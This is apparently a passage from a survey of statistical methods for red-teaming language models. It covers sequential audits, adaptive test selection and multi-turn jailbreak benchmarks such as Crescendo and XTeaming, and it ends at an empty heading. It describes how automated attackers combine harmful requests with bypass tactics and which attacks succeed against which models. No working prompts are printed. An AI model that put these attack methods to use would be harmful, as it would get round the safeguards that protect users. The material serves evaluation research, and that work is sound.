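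These small numbers of tests also depend on a lenient failure-rate threshold. Suppose a safety rule allows a failure rate of 1% and the auditor has found a group that fails 5% of the time. A bet on 5% multiplies the evidence by 5 after each failure and by 0.96 after each pass, so the evidence takes roughly 90 tests to reach 20.

### Learned bets and late starts

Like the earlier bet on 1%, a fixed bet on 60% accuracy has a break-even point, and it loses against failure modes with failure rates below about 26%. A bet on 75% accuracy would reject the model's hypothesis after about 95 tests on a group that fails 25% of the time, but the auditor doesn't know beforehand which accuracy to bet on.

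Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor learn which accuracy to bet on. The auditor keeps a list of possible accuracies below 85%, gives more weight to those that would have earned the most so far, and bets on the weighted average.

A second problem is that the auditor may spend many tests searching for a failure mode before finding one. Suppose the first 30 tests come from groups where the target does well, and two of them fail. With the fixed bet, the evidence falls to 0.0004. If the auditor then finds a group where the target is 60% accurate, the evidence takes about 61 more tests to reach 20.

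The change-point variant reduces this delay by dividing the starting capital among many possible starting times. The share assigned to test 31 stays untouched during the first 30 tests. If the auditor divides the capital evenly over 250 starting times, that share must grow 5,000-fold to reach 20 on its own, which takes about 49 tests. Shares with slightly earlier or later starts grow too, so the actual wait is shorter.

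### Why a target can't pass before test m

The auditor's hypothesis is that the strategy will settle on a failure mode by test m. Suppose m is 40 and the target has passed the first 39 tests. The hypothesis could still be true, because the strategy might turn to a failure mode on the 40th test and stay there.

Zhou and colleagues prove this by comparing any audit in which the strategy never settles on a failure mode with a second audit that chooses the same groups up to test 39 and only failure modes from test 40 onwards. The first 39 results can't be used to tell the two audits apart. The hypothesis is true in the second audit, so a valid method may reject it at most 5% of the time. Within those 39 tests, the method must therefore also reject it at most 5% of the time in the first audit, where it is false. Before test m, a valid method is thus no more likely to pass a target that should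 pass than one that shouldn't.

From test m onwards, the auditor bets that the target's accuracy is above 85%. Each pass multiplies the betting score by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so the score needs at least 19 passes in a row to reach 20. If m is 40, the target can pass the audit at about the 58th test at the earliest. If the limit is a failure rate of 1%, the largest factor is 1/0.99, and the auditor needs at least 299 passes in a row after the search period, the same number of clean tests as in the fixed-size calculation.

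m determines how thorough the search must be before the target can pass. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger m when the stakes are high or failure modes may be rare. They also suggest setting m to the number of cases a typical user would try before trusting the system.

### Science questions with simulated failures

The main experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated the target's results instead of running a language model. They set a separate accuracy for each combination of subject and education level, keeping biology and physics at 85% or more. The table shows the accuracy for chemistry in the four versions of the simulated target.

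| Simulated weakness | Accuracy on chemistry questions |
|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
| None | 92% to 96% |

The adaptive auditor was a program without access to the subject labels. It turned each question into an embedding and, after every result, retrained a few neural networks to predict which questions the target would fail. It concentrated on the questions with the lowest predicted scores, but when no group of questions seemed to be below the threshold, it tested those whose predictions were uncertain. Each audit could use up to 250 tests, m was 40, and Zhou and colleagues repeated every setting 100 times.

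The learned bet detected failure modes more often than the fixed bet, and it detected the most when combined with the change-point method. Adding that method to the fixed bet made little difference. Zhou and colleagues explain that a learned bet without a late start has to choose accuracies that would have worked across all tests from the first, including those before the auditor found anything.

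For comparison, they ran auditors whose strategies didn't change during the audit. One sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels, and another followed a model trained beforehand on 30 extra questions. Both detected far fewer failure modes than the adaptive auditor and often passed a target that had a failure mode. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start could reject the model's hypothesis after only 15 to 25 tests. The other auditors did worse because they had to find that group first.

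No method reported a failure mode when the target had none. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the upper bound on each method's false-alarm rate is 2.95%, consistent with the guarantee of 5%. The adaptive auditors needed many more tests than the fixed ones to pass this target because they were better at finding the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

The simulated weakness was easier to find than many that concern red teams. Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, so about two in five random draws are chemistry questions. In the version with the large weakness, the target's accuracy over the whole pool was at most 75%, so the entire pool was already a failure mode. The weakness also depended on the question's subject, which embeddings capture well. A target that fails because of how a request is phrased would be a harder test for this auditor.

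Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with m at 10 and at 70 and got similar results. They found the same pattern in a collection of 11,788 bird pictures, with simulated accuracies that were lowest for 18 black species. An audit of science questions took 15 minutes on average with two processor cores, mostly to retrain the networks. This is little time compared with the judging if a person needs several minutes for each response.

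### An audit of clinical notes

The second experiment used real errors from a hospital's language-model system, which had extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. People had annotated the same notes in 28 categories, which gives 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the annotators in 88% of comparisons, but agreement by category ranged from 58% for whether a patient was high priority to 100% for the date of last substance use.

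Zhou and colleagues set q to 0.83, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below it. A single category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% required, so a failure mode has to span more than one category. The two worst categories together make up 7.1% of the comparisons and have an average agreement of 63%, so failure modes existed.

Each audit started with 20 random comparisons and could use up to 400, and m was again 40. Apart from an auditor who knew beforehand which categories were weak, the learned bet with the change-point method again detected failure modes most often and with the fewest tests. The adaptive auditor tested weak categories much more often than strong ones; the rank correlation between a category's agreement and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. A second run with q at 0.85 gave a similar ranking of methods.

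With 40 repeats per method, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Since the system did have failure modes, this experiment measures how well the methods detect them, but not how often the methods raise false alarms on real data.

### Single questions and generated prompts

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the auditor draws at random from a group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs. In the study's main text, the auditor samples from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores. But in the appendix on the GPQA experiment, the auditor usually picks the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy and then removes it from the pool.

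The difference matters because a single question can fail much more often than any common group. Suppose a pool of 2,000 questions contains 14 that the target always fails, and the target answers the rest correctly. The smallest group that counts has 100 questions, and the worst group of that size has an accuracy of 86%, so the model's hypothesis is true. An auditor who could recognise the 14 questions and sent four of them would see four failures. The evidence would reach 51, and the auditor would reject a true hypothesis. The guarantee would hold for an auditor who drew at random from the worst 100 questions.

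The GPQA experiment couldn't reveal this problem. In the version without a failure mode, every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, so the bets stayed fair even when the auditor picked questions one at a time. A better check would use a target that fails badly on a few scattered questions but has no common group below the threshold.

Generated prompts, which are common in red teaming, create a related difficulty. In another version of the GPQA experiment, the auditor chose at each step among nine questions from a bank written by a language model, one for each combination of three subjects and three levels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such an audit apply to the generator's questions rather than to the population of interest. A failure mode found this way may be rarer than ε in real use, and a pass means only that the auditor found no failure mode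 among the kinds of question the generator writes.

A red team that has a sample of real traffic can satisfy the requirement more directly. Before each test, it can rank the sampled prompts by predicted risk, take the riskiest 5%, and draw one of them at random. But no such sample exists for an attack that nobody has used yet, and the size of the group is unknown.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence about the target as a whole only if the auditor is good at finding failure modes. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, provided the strategy is *consistent*. A strategy is consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the average scores of the groups it chooses eventually settle below q. One consistent strategy is to keep sampling at random while improving a model of where the target fails. The theorem doesn't give a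 value of m that is large enough for a particular campaign, so it can't be used to certify a target that gets a pass after 60 tests.

Testers can measure an auditor's strength by running it on targets with planted weaknesses, much as Kaur proposes for red-teaming procedures. The GPQA experiment did this for automated auditors and one kind of weakness. Zhou and colleagues did not test human auditors, and they list measuring auditor quality as future work.

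### Three designs for other questions

Other researchers have built tests that a tester can stop at any time but measure something different. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, check whether a new version of a model behaves differently from an old one. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates average performance on a fixed pool of questions. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate the same kind of average using earlier models' records.

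| Design | What it measures | Main assumptions | Tests needed or saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether any common group is below a threshold | Random draws from groups of known size | 15 to 25 tests if the auditor knows the weak group |
| Richter and colleagues | Whether two versions' scores differ by more than a tolerance | Random prompts and access to both versions | Hundreds of prompts, or about 100 for a large change |
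| *CELEUS* | Average over a fixed pool and the population behind it | Known selection probabilities and one fixed result per question | 54% to 62% fewer than another anytime-valid method |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Average over a fixed pool | Known selection probabilities | No consistent saving over uniform draws |

*CELEUS* and Hsu and Shekhar's method both sample from a fixed pool and measure an average, so neither is designed to find the worst group. In the clinical notes, a narrow interval around the overall agreement of 88% would be correct, but it wouldn't reveal the category with 58% agreement. Richter and colleagues' test uses a stream of prompts instead of a fixed pool, but it also concerns typical behaviour, because it compares the scores of the two versions over all prompts.

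### Detecting a change between versions

Richter and colleagues send each prompt to both versions and score each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier results, turns each score into a number that tends to be higher for the old version. If the numbers are 0.2 for the old version's response and −0.1 for the new one's, the evidence is multiplied by 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. If the two versions behave alike, this factor is 1 on average. To ignore small changes, the tester divides each factor by a number slightly above 1, which depends on how large a change is tolerated.

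In the first experiment, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained further to undo their safety training, and ten versions of each were saved along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions closest to the original. When a model was compared with itself, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. In a translation experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

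Setting the tolerance is harder. In two of the settings with a tolerance, 3 of 24 runs reported a change larger than allowed even though the estimated difference was within the tolerance. If the true false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, about 12% of batches of 24 runs would have three or more false alarms, so chance may explain these results. The tolerance also uses a distance that the researchers had to estimate from the models' responses.

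A red team could run this test after each update to decide whether its earlier findings need checking again. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a rare trigger causes bad behaviour. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a run of 4,000 random prompts has only a 33% chance of including it. Because the test detects differences between two versions, it can't reveal a weakness that both share.

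### Estimating an average with fewer judgments

*CELEUS* adapts the active-testing estimators described earlier so that the tester can stop at any time. Before the evaluation, a cheap model predicts the result for every question in the pool. After each new test, the method calculates

(known results + predictions for the rest)/N + (new result − its prediction)/(N · probability of choosing it),

where N is the size of the pool. Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions and the first part of this formula gives a failure rate of 20%. The tester then draws a question that had a selection probability of 0.002 and a predicted failure probability of 0.3. If the target fails, the result is 0.2 + 0.7/2, or 55%. If it passes, the result is 0.2 − 0.3/2, or 5%. These values jump about, but whatever has happened before, each is right on average, so a bettor can bet on them and build a confidence sequence.

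The experiments measured how many judgments it took to narrow the interval to 5 percentage points. The baseline was a standard anytime-valid method with uniform sampling. The table gives the medians for tasks on sentiment, exam questions and news topics.

| Task | Pool size | Baseline | *CELEUS* with uniform draws and no predictions | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
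| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The version with uniform draws and no predictions achieved between 62% and 82% of the saving. Most of the improvement therefore comes from how *CELEUS* builds its intervals rather than from choosing informative questions. The saving also depends on the baseline. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the usual approximate formula gives an interval 5 points wide with about 1,540 random questions, even in the worst case. *CELEUS* needed at least twice as many, but it allows the audit to stop at any time.

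Extending the result from the pool to the population behind it adds a margin that depends on the size of the pool, not on the number of tests. With the settings in these experiments, a pool of 3,500 questions could not give an interval 5 points wide for the population, even if the tester ran all of them. Many red-teaming pools are smaller. A tester can still report a narrower interval for the pool alone.

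The paper also warns against using the same results both to divide the questions into groups and to calculate the interval, as an earlier method, Cer-Eval, does. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

### When uniform sampling does as well

Hsu and Shekhar extended a method by Wu and colleagues, which predicts a new model's answers from older models' records but assumes a fixed budget. They replaced its interval with a confidence sequence and tried several rules for choosing the next question. One rule picks the questions expected to produce the most evidence against both ends of the current interval.

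No rule was best in all their simulations, which used 500 questions and several kinds of new model. Uniform sampling combined with a simple bet was competitive in every simulation. Predictions were less useful when the new model differed from the older ones, as a target might after new safety training.

Uniform sampling does well partly because questions that are rarely chosen limit how much a bettor can stake. A result from such a question gets a large weight, so the bettor has to keep enough capital in reserve to survive it. For a candidate accuracy of 50%, the largest safe stake in Hsu and Shekhar's formula is 0.67 with uniform draws, but it falls to 0.05 if the least likely question has only a twentieth of its uniform probability. The evidence then grows slowly even when the sampling rule chooses informative questions.

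These results are preliminary. Each comparison of the practical rules averages only 16 runs per setting, and the older models' records come from a single benchmark. Hsu and Shekhar also caution that the simplified algorithm in their experiments, which checks a grid of candidate values, doesn't in general have the guarantee they prove for the exact method.

### Conversations with several turns

The tests in a conversation aren't independent, because each reply depends on what came before. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between language models in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. They found that, because of this dependence, methods that treat every item as an independent draw can rank one model above another when the two are equally good on average. They avoid the problem by averaging the scores within each conversation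 and treating the average as one observation, so a hundred judged turns from five conversations count as five tests. The remedy is the same for families of similar prompts.

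## Experiments on adaptive red teaming and on the size of the budget

The audits in the previous section were designed to reach a formal verdict. Most automated red-teaming systems are simply meant to find as many failures as possible before the budget runs out. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft Research. One language model, the Challenger, writes the tests, and another judges the responses. After each result, CART picks the kind of failure to look for next.

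### How CART chooses the next test

CART sorts possible failures into 12 risk categories, such as invented facts, needless refusals and obeying instructions hidden in a document. It starts with one test in each category. This first pass gives only weak evidence, because even if every category had a true failure rate of 10%, all 12 tests would pass in 28% of campaigns.

After the first pass, CART uses Thompson sampling. For each category, it draws a random number from

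Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. This distribution is wide for a category with few tests and narrow for one with many. The table works through one round with three made-up categories.

| Category | Tests so far | Failures | Distribution | Draw in this round | Chance of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.29 | 36% |
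| B | 10 | 4 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.47 | 64% |
| C | 20 | 1 | Beta(2, 20) | 0.06 | under 1% |

B has the highest draw, so the Challenger writes a test for B. If the target fails it, B's distribution becomes Beta(6, 7), and A's chance of being tested next falls to 31%. If the target passes, B's distribution becomes Beta(5, 8), and A's chance rises to 40%. A could still be chosen because a single pass is weak evidence, while 19 passes in 20 tests have almost ruled out C. The draws don't depend on how many tests remain, so a tester can use them without knowing the budget.

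CART gives each failure a risk score of up to 5, based on its severity, how widely the harm could spread, how easily it recurs and how confident the judge is. But this score doesn't affect the draws, which count every failure equally, so a category with frequent minor failures gets more tests than one with rare dangerous failures.

Thompson sampling chooses only the category. The Challenger also receives a testing strategy, a summary of earlier tests and an instruction to vary features such as the language, format and setting. Every fourth test is meant to start from a stored prompt. In one 99-round run, the first pass found no failures and the 13th test found one. CART then concentrated on the two weakest categories, which together received 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass. An even spread would have given the two a total of 14 or 15.

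### Adaptive runs against fixed prompts

Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested seven targets: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6. Claude was the Challenger and Gemini the judge throughout the main experiments. For the baseline, they sent stored prompts to the target unchanged and used the same judge.

| Collection of stored prompts | Prompts | Adaptive rounds per run |
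|---|---|---|
| Frontier, mostly from published lists of threats to AI systems | 76 | 1,000 |
| JAH, from three public benchmarks | 760 | 1,000 |
| Agentic, tasks in which the target uses simulated tools | 3,254 | 3,200 |

They report that the adaptive runs had a higher failure rate and average risk score for every target that had a baseline. The gap was largest on the tasks with tools, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures. The failure rate for GLM-5.2 on JAH was 15 percentage points higher with CART than with the stored prompts.

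The adaptive and baseline runs probably had different numbers of tests. Zhang, Lv and colleagues don't state how many tests each baseline used. If they sent each stored prompt once, the adaptive run was 13 times as long on Frontier, about a third longer on JAH and slightly shorter on the tasks with tools. A longer run doesn't necessarily have a higher failure rate, but it gives an adaptive search more time to find weak categories and concentrate on them. Each adaptive round also takes about three model calls, compared with two for a stored prompt.

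The adaptive runs also covered much more than the JAH prompts they started from, which mostly concern harmful requests. Their failure rates were highest for claims about the model's own identity, needless refusals, invented facts and poorly expressed uncertainty, and among the lowest for giving in to attempts to bypass the safeguards. Part of CART's advantage may therefore come from testing for faults that are more common.

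The JAH results are more mixed when broken down by the ability tested. Three abilities had results for all seven targets with both methods. In these 21 comparisons, the average risk score was higher with CART in 13 and lower in eight. For proper use of tools, CART recorded a risk of zero for four targets in which the stored prompts had found some weakness. Zhang, Lv and colleagues warn that a zero doesn't prove safety, and they don't report how many tests each figure is based on. A search that leaves an area after a few passes can easily record a zero there.

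They also warn that all these rates describe what the search found, not how common failures are in real use. Reweighting could correct only the balance between categories, because nobody knows how likely the Challenger was to write each prompt. The study reports no confidence intervals, and its authors call the gaps descriptive.

### Who writes the tests and who judges them

Another experiment tested every combination of the seven models as Challenger and judge, in 49 runs. The target was always Kimi K2.6, and the stored prompts came from the Frontier collection. The table shows how the measured failure rate varied across the seven judges.

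| Challenger | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 57.8% | 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.3% | 25.8% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.7% | 23.3% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.0% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7% | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.3% | 13.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.1% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| None (stored prompts) | 0% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The same target's failure rate therefore ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, depending on which models wrote and judged the tests. All 49 adaptive rates were above the highest rate for stored prompts. But the percentages in the last row correspond to only zero to four failures among 72 or 73 prompts, so if the prompts were random draws, even the 0% results would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4%.

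Zhang, Lv and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the variation between runs to the Challenger and 5.6% to the judge. The remaining 20.5% reflects particular pairings and chance, which can't be separated because each pairing was run only once. These shares depend heavily on GPT-5.5, which was a far more productive Challenger than the others. Without its runs as Challenger, the same calculation gives about 40% for the Challenger, 22% for the judge and 38% for the rest.

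The choice of judge affected the failure rate most when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests. The rate was 27.7% with Claude as judge and 77.0% with Gemini. Each verdict also influences the next test, so the two runs soon contained different prompts, and the gap doesn't directly measure how strict the two judges are.

Six other models separately reviewed all 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was Challenger, target and judge, and agreed with 98.9% of the pass or fail verdicts. High agreement is easier to reach when most cases are clear passes, and only 17.5% of the tests failed in the table's run with Kimi in all three roles. The review also didn't cover any tests by GPT-5.5, where the choice of judge mattered most. Having Claude and Gemini judge each other's saved responses from those runs would show how much of the gap comes from the verdicts.

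### Whether the failure rate settles

Zhang, Lv and colleagues also tracked the cumulative failure rates of the seven GPT-5.5 runs as the runs grew from 15 to 285 tests. The rates moved a lot at first and then flattened. Between 225 and 285 tests, none varied by more than 1.5 percentage points, and the average of the seven went from 57.73% to 57.83%. They conclude that the rates had become stable.

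A cumulative rate flattens partly because each new test changes it less as the total grows. The last 15 tests of a 285-test run can change a rate of 58% by at most about three points, even if all of them pass. The failure rate of the new tests alone is more informative. The published averages imply that this rate was 58.2% on average for the last 60 tests in each run, compared with 57.7% for the first 225, so the average failure rate was steady. In a single run, the rate for the last 60 tests could have differed from the earlier rate by up to seven points.

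The level at which a rate settles still depends on the search. With the same target and Challenger, the seven rates ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% at 285 tests. In the earlier example of two equally common categories with failure rates of 1% and 30%, Thompson sampling would eventually send almost all its tests to the worse category, so the recorded rate would settle near 30%, about twice the overall rate.

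The failure rate can also stay steady when a run keeps finding variations of one failure, so a steady rate doesn't mean that the search has run out of new weaknesses. The experiment covers one Challenger, one target and one run per judge, and it ends well short of the 1,000 and 3,200 rounds in the main comparisons.

### Adaptive and random choice with the same budget

CART uses a capable model to write new prompts and uses earlier results to choose the category. Separating the effects of these two changes would require runs in which the same Challenger writes tests for randomly chosen categories. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, made a similar comparison with their own system. They started from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that people had used to get past safeguards. In each trial, an attacker model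 wrote a prompt from one request and one tactic.

The random version chose each pair at random. The adaptive version considered 500 random pairs at a time and used a small neural network to predict which would succeed. It then applied Thompson sampling, drawing a score for each pair from a bell curve around the prediction and choosing the pair with the highest score. Because the network learned from embeddings, a success with one pair also raised the scores of similar pairs. Both versions ran 10,000 trials with the same attacker and judge, and took about the same time. The table shows the results against Llama-3-70B.

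| Selection | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Adaptive, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Adaptive, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

With less exploration, the adaptive version had five times as many successes as random selection but covered only 22% more requests. With more exploration, it had far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests than random selection, and its attacks were about as varied. The pattern was similar for the other two targets. A red team that wants many examples for training a safer model might prefer less exploration, while one looking for different weaknesses would do better with more.

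A short campaign may end before the network has learned much. Zymet and colleagues found that what it learns can carry over to another target. After 10,000 trials against Mistral 7B, they used the trained networks against Llama-3-70B without further learning. The attack success rate was 18.4% with more exploration and 25.4% with less, compared with 8.8% for random selection. A tester with records from one model could therefore begin the next campaign with a useful selector.

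### Conversations under common limits

Some attacks spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Developers of these attacks usually choose their own test budgets and judges, so the published success rates are hard to compare. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five of these attacks on 159 harmful requests.

They first gave each method its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target per request. They then allowed every method at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. They also compared each method's own judge with a stricter standard, under which three different judges all had to agree that the attack had succeeded. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

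| Method | Original budget, own judge | Common limits, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Common limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and FITD drops from second to last. The smaller budget hardly affects FITD, but most of its successes disappear when all three judges have to agree. Both changes greatly reduce CoA's successes. Against the other three targets, Crescendo is the best method when all methods have the same limits and three judges are used.

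Small gaps between methods could be due to chance. With 159 requests, XTeaming's seven-point lead over Crescendo is about one and a half standard errors, if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo did five points better with the smaller budget than with the larger one, which may also be due to chance.

Using the same limits for every method also affects some methods more than others. XTeaming is designed to restart with a different plan, so a ban on restarts removes part of the method. The strict standard may also penalise methods with lenient judges twice. A success reported by the lenient judge may not count, and if the method ends the conversation at that point, the target may not yet have given a response that the other two judges would count.

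The best method can also depend on how many complete attempts a tester can make. Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared the ways XTeaming and Crescendo write prompts. XTeaming's used a different plan for each attempt, while Crescendo's used the same general plan every time and relied on random variation. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few attempts, while XTeaming's improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. A tester who might lose access early would therefore do better with Crescendo's.

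### Conversations that end before a failure

If a conversation stops after ten turns without a failure, the tester knows only that any first failure would have come later. Statisticians call such a result *censored*. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Suppose a tester makes one attempt at each of 100 harmful requests, and ten succeed. The tester then loses access before making a second attempt at 40 of the other 90. Of the 50 that get a second attempt, ten succeed. Counting the 40 unfinished requests as safe gives a success rate of 20% within two attempts, while leaving them out gives 20 out of 60, or 33%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medicine, uses each request for as long as the tester kept trying it. The estimated share that withstands two attempts is

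(1 − 10/100) · (1 − 10/50) = 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72,

so the estimated success rate is 28%. For more attempts, each stage adds a factor of 1 − d/n, where n is the number of requests still in play and d is the number that fail at that stage.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies this estimator to AI agents that receive harmful tasks, to estimate the share of tasks on which the attack has succeeded after one strategy, two strategies and so on. All tasks in the paper have the same maximum number of strategies, so a simple count gives the same curve. The estimator is more useful when a campaign ends without warning and leaves some requests with many attempts and others with few.

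It assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to what would have happened next. If the tester in the example had dropped the 40 requests because the target's refusals sounded firm, and none of them would have succeeded on the second attempt, the correct figure would be 20% instead of 28%.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by setting a limit for each prompt before seeing any responses to it. The aim is to predict, for each new prompt, a number of responses that one can probably draw before the first unsafe one. The limits can differ between prompts as long as the expected total stays within the budget. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 10,000 responses, a limit of ten for every prompt would reveal nothing about failures after the tenth response. A limit of 100 for 100 randomly chosen prompts stays within the same budget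 and can reveal a first failure as late as the hundredth response. But the tester can't extend a conversation when the target starts to weaken, since the limit would then depend on the responses.

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), the budget for each conversation and the predicted bound can both change during the evaluation. The calculation then has to account for conversations that the procedure stopped early. Some earlier methods that the paper cites do this by weighting each observed result by the inverse of the probability that the tester would continue long enough to see it.

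For example, suppose 100 conversations have each had one turn without a failure. Half look risky, and the tester continues each of these with probability 0.8. The others continue with probability 0.2. The tester therefore runs a second turn in 40 risky-looking conversations, of which 20 fail, and in ten safe-looking ones, of which one fails. The raw failure rate is 21 out of 50, or 42%. With weights of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, the estimate is

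(20 · 1.25 + 1 · 5)/100 = 30%.

As with the weighting of adaptively chosen prompts, the tester must know these probabilities, and none of them can be zero.

### One attempt against the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They describe a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat that fails the first condition. The attack mentioned earlier, which needed only one success among 392 responses, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older attack. But the older attack got only one response, to the final version of a prompt it had refined over 500 steps. A fairer comparison would have given it a response to each of 392 of its intermediate prompts.

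They compare this to judging one treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. A significance test can't fix the problem, because the two rates measure different things.

In one experiment, researchers sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings of the target. The success rate for a single response was about 20% under almost all settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded was much higher under settings that made the target's output more varied. These settings reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% with either one response or 49 per request. If 16 always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and four never do, the rate for a single response is still 20%, but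 the chance that at least one of 49 succeeds averages about 90% across the requests.

Zymet and colleagues' results on HarmBench show how much a large budget can matter. Their trained selector succeeded on 93.4% of requests against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts at each. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, at least one of 150 independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The selector's training had also included 10,000 trials on the same target.

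The test prompts can fail to meet the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published set that were supposed to violate a company's rules on political activities. Complying with one would clearly violate the rules, complying with seven would be borderline, and complying with two would be acceptable. A high "success rate" on such prompts may mean only that the target answers reasonable questions.

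They recommend defining the quantity before measuring it, checking that compliance with each prompt would be a failure, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. CART's rates partly meet this standard for comparisons between targets, because CART used the same Challenger, judge and number of rounds for every target. The comparison with stored prompts is weaker evidence about safety, because it measures the difference between two ways of testing.

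### Counting the cost of a success

A conventional attack success rate gives the same credit to a success on the first call as to one on the 250th. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose reducing the credit according to the number of calls to the target. An unsuccessful attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − c · (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the maximum number of extra calls, and c sets the size of the penalty. With their value of 0.2 for c, a success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the end scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate, which they recommend reporting alongside the ordinary one.

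One experiment compared two iterative attacks, GCG (up to 250 steps) and PAIR (up to 20), with PAP, which makes a single attempt.

| Target | GCG: ordinary | GCG: cost-aware | PAIR: ordinary | PAIR: cost-aware | PAP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54% | 45.3% | 17% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 39.0% | 31% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53% | 45.1% | 60% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

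PAIR's cost-aware score is exactly a fifth lower than its ordinary score in every row, so every success must have received the full penalty, as if it had come on the last permitted call. Under Menon and Cheng's definition, an attack stops when it succeeds, but they also report that PAIR used all 20 steps in their experiments. The cost-aware score therefore doesn't measure how quickly PAIR succeeded.

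The count for GCG is also problematic. GCG ran all 250 steps, but the score counts only the steps up to the prompt that the algorithm rated best. Nobody could have known which prompt that was until the run had finished.

The formula has a more general weakness, because it measures steps as a share of each attack's own maximum. Success at PAIR's last step is penalized as much as success at GCG's, although GCG has taken more than ten times as many steps by then. With c at 0.2, the penalty also can't exceed a fifth of the success rate, so an attack that succeeds on 60% of requests at the end of its budget scores 48% and ranks above one that succeeds on 45% at the first attempt. A developer whose monitoring would block an attacker after ten calls should rank the second attack higher.

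Calls to the target are only one of the resources a red-teaming campaign uses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that attacks making the same number of calls can differ by orders of magnitude in the computing they need. Plotting the success rate against the amount of a resource used avoids having to choose a penalty for using it. Developers can read off the success rate at the number of calls their monitoring would allow, and a red team whose experts read every response can plot success against the number of responses judged.

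## Records of real campaigns: how they end and what they report

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually set the budget themselves. At a company, testing may instead end because of a manager's decision, a release date or an accident, and people who read the results may never learn which.

### Testing after the software is finished

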